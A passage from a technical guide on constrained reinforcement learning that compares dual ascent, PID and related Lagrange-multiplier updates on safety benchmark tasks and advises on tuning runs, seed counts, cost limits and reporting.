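| Hopper, velocity | 607; 22.6 | 1579; 21.4 | 20.7; 9.5 | 83; 114 |
| Swimmer, velocity | 64; 30.5 | 67; 24.7 | 8.7; 12.8 | 28; 116 |
| Car, Button | 0.5; 25.8 | −1.4; 32.7 | 11.8; 12.3 | 214; 108 |
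| Car, Goal | 27.7; 26.8 | 6.2; 24.6 | 7.2; 6.1 | 141; 148 |
| Point, Button | 9.1; 24.1 | 1.4; 24.0 | 5.1; 5.0 | 83; 125 |
| Point, Goal | 21.8; 22.0 | 6.4; 25.1 | 7.1; 6.5 | 112; 144 |

PID recovered faster on seven of the nine tasks but violated the limit more often on seven. Both can happen because noise constantly pushes a run that has settled at its limit over it, while a run with wide swings crosses the limit rarely but stays above it for longer. The sizes of the violations would show which update did less harm, but the paper does not report them.

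CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks, and on eight of them no baseline in the table met it with a higher return. CSPO also recovered faster than both baselines on all nine tasks, and APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty to dual ascent, did so on eight. CSPO and APPO both contain a proportional term, so their fast recovery supports adding one.

The comparison is weaker evidence against PID control. Belouadah and colleagues chose α separately for navigation and velocity tasks. Their table of training parameters lists a multiplier learning rate of 0.035 for the PID baseline, which PID control does not use, but no values for K_P, K_I or K_D.

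### The OmniSafe benchmark

Ji and colleagues built the OmniSafe benchmark to check the library's algorithms against published results. Three of them also co-wrote CUP, one of the methods included, but they did not develop dual ascent or PID control. The benchmark reports results for 14 tasks after 10 million steps with a limit of 25. The table compares dual ascent with PID control within each learning algorithm.

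| Number of tasks out of 14 | PPO, dual ascent | PPO, PID | TRPO, dual ascent | TRPO, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher return of the pair | 12 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| Mean cost above the limit | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Best feasible of the pair | 7 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

With PPO, PID had lower returns than dual ascent on all eight navigation tasks, as it did on all four in the CSPO paper. On the point robot's Goal task, its return was 8.4, compared with 13.0 for dual ascent. With TRPO, PID was slightly ahead on the same task, 19.2 to 18.5. PID control therefore doesn't always lower navigation returns, and the low returns with PPO may come from how PID's gains interact with PPO's updates.

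PID made PPO's final costs more consistent. On the navigation tasks, the median standard deviation of cost was 10 under PID and 47 under dual ascent. With TRPO, the medians were 10 and 11 respectively, so this advantage may not extend to other algorithms.

These results also come from the end of training. OmniSafe's *Case Study* examines violations throughout training on four tasks with five seeds, and describes large oscillations under PPO-Lagrangian and much smaller extremes under PID. The results appear only as plots, which omit points more than three standard deviations from the mean and therefore leave out some of the extremes being compared.

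### Which runs to make first

These comparisons don't show that any one update is best on every task, so the choice has to be based on runs on the task itself. The choice depends first on whether violations during training matter. If they don't, dual ascent may be enough, provided the final policy is chosen well from those saved. Picking the highest return among policies with a measured cost below the limit favours policies whose cost was underestimated by chance, so the chosen policy needs a second test on new episodes.

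Eleven runs are usually enough to tell whether there is any oscillation to damp. The first two, one that ignores cost and one that minimizes cost alone, give the range of costs within which a limit matters. The other nine use dual ascent at three step sizes a factor of ten apart, with three seeds each, and log cost and λ. Averaging λ over whole cycles then estimates λ* with less compute than a full sweep of fixed multipliers like that of Spoor and colleagues, which takes 250 runs per task.

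All of these runs should use the learning algorithm intended for the final policy. In a preliminary test on the point robot's Circle task, Spoor and colleagues found that PPO had a better trade-off between return and cost than soft actor-critic.

### What to vary, and how many seeds

If dual ascent settles quickly at one of the step sizes, there is no reason to add more gains. If it keeps oscillating, the next step is to calculate K_P from the measured period and test half, one and two times that value, with K_D at zero. The starting value of λ should also be tested. Belouadah and colleagues tried four starting values and four step sizes, and found PPO-Lagrangian sensitive to both. Large starting values often made it over-conservative, while small ones sometimes led to long violations. Every method in the comparison, including dual ascent, should get the same number of tuning runs.

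A comparison should use at least two cost limits, chosen to suit the task. The usual limit of 25 is 45% of unconstrained PPO's cost on the point robot's Goal task, 7% on the car's Button task and less than 3% on the ant's velocity task. Limits about a quarter and half of the way from the lowest achievable cost to the unconstrained cost avoid the extremes that hide oscillation. Using the same gains at both limits tests whether they work beyond the setting they were tuned on.

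Three seeds are enough to discard bad settings, but ranking the good ones requires more. If cost varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 8.39, as in the Button example, two methods with ten seeds each must differ by about 7.5 in mean cost before the gap exceeds two standard errors. With five seeds each, the gap must be about 10.6. Detecting a difference of 3 by the same criterion requires about 63 seeds per method. Ten seeds not used for tuning are a reasonable minimum for the final comparison, and the spread in the first runs indicates whether more are needed.

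### Matching the remedy to the symptom

| What the log contains | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| Cost and λ keep swinging, with λ a quarter-cycle behind | Add or raise K_P |
| One large overshoot, then steady cost | Start λ closer to λ*, or raise K_I and K_P together |
| λ far above its later level, cost near zero for many iterations | Cap the integral or pause integration at the cap |
| λ jumps at every iteration while cost is steady | Collect more episodes, then filter the proportional term lightly |
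| Gains fail when the reward's units change | Scale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient |
| Gains work early in training but not later | Adapt K_P to the cost gradient, as CSPO does |
| Swings remain at every K_P tested | Check for delays and the order of updates, then try optimistic steps for both players |

It is best to make one change at a time and keep it only if the summed violation falls without an unacceptable loss of return. Adaptive controllers and optimistic policy updates are the last changes to try because they require more code and more settings.

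### What to report

A reader can judge a comparison of updates only if the paper includes the following:

- the step size or gains, the starting value of λ, any caps and filters, and the units of reward and cost
- the number of episodes behind each cost estimate, and whether λ changes before or after the policy
- the number of tuning runs for each method, and whether its settings differ between tasks
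- final return and cost for every seed, including runs that failed
- summed violation, share of violating iterations and mean violation size, counted from the first iteration
- cost and λ for individual runs, without smoothing or removal of outliers
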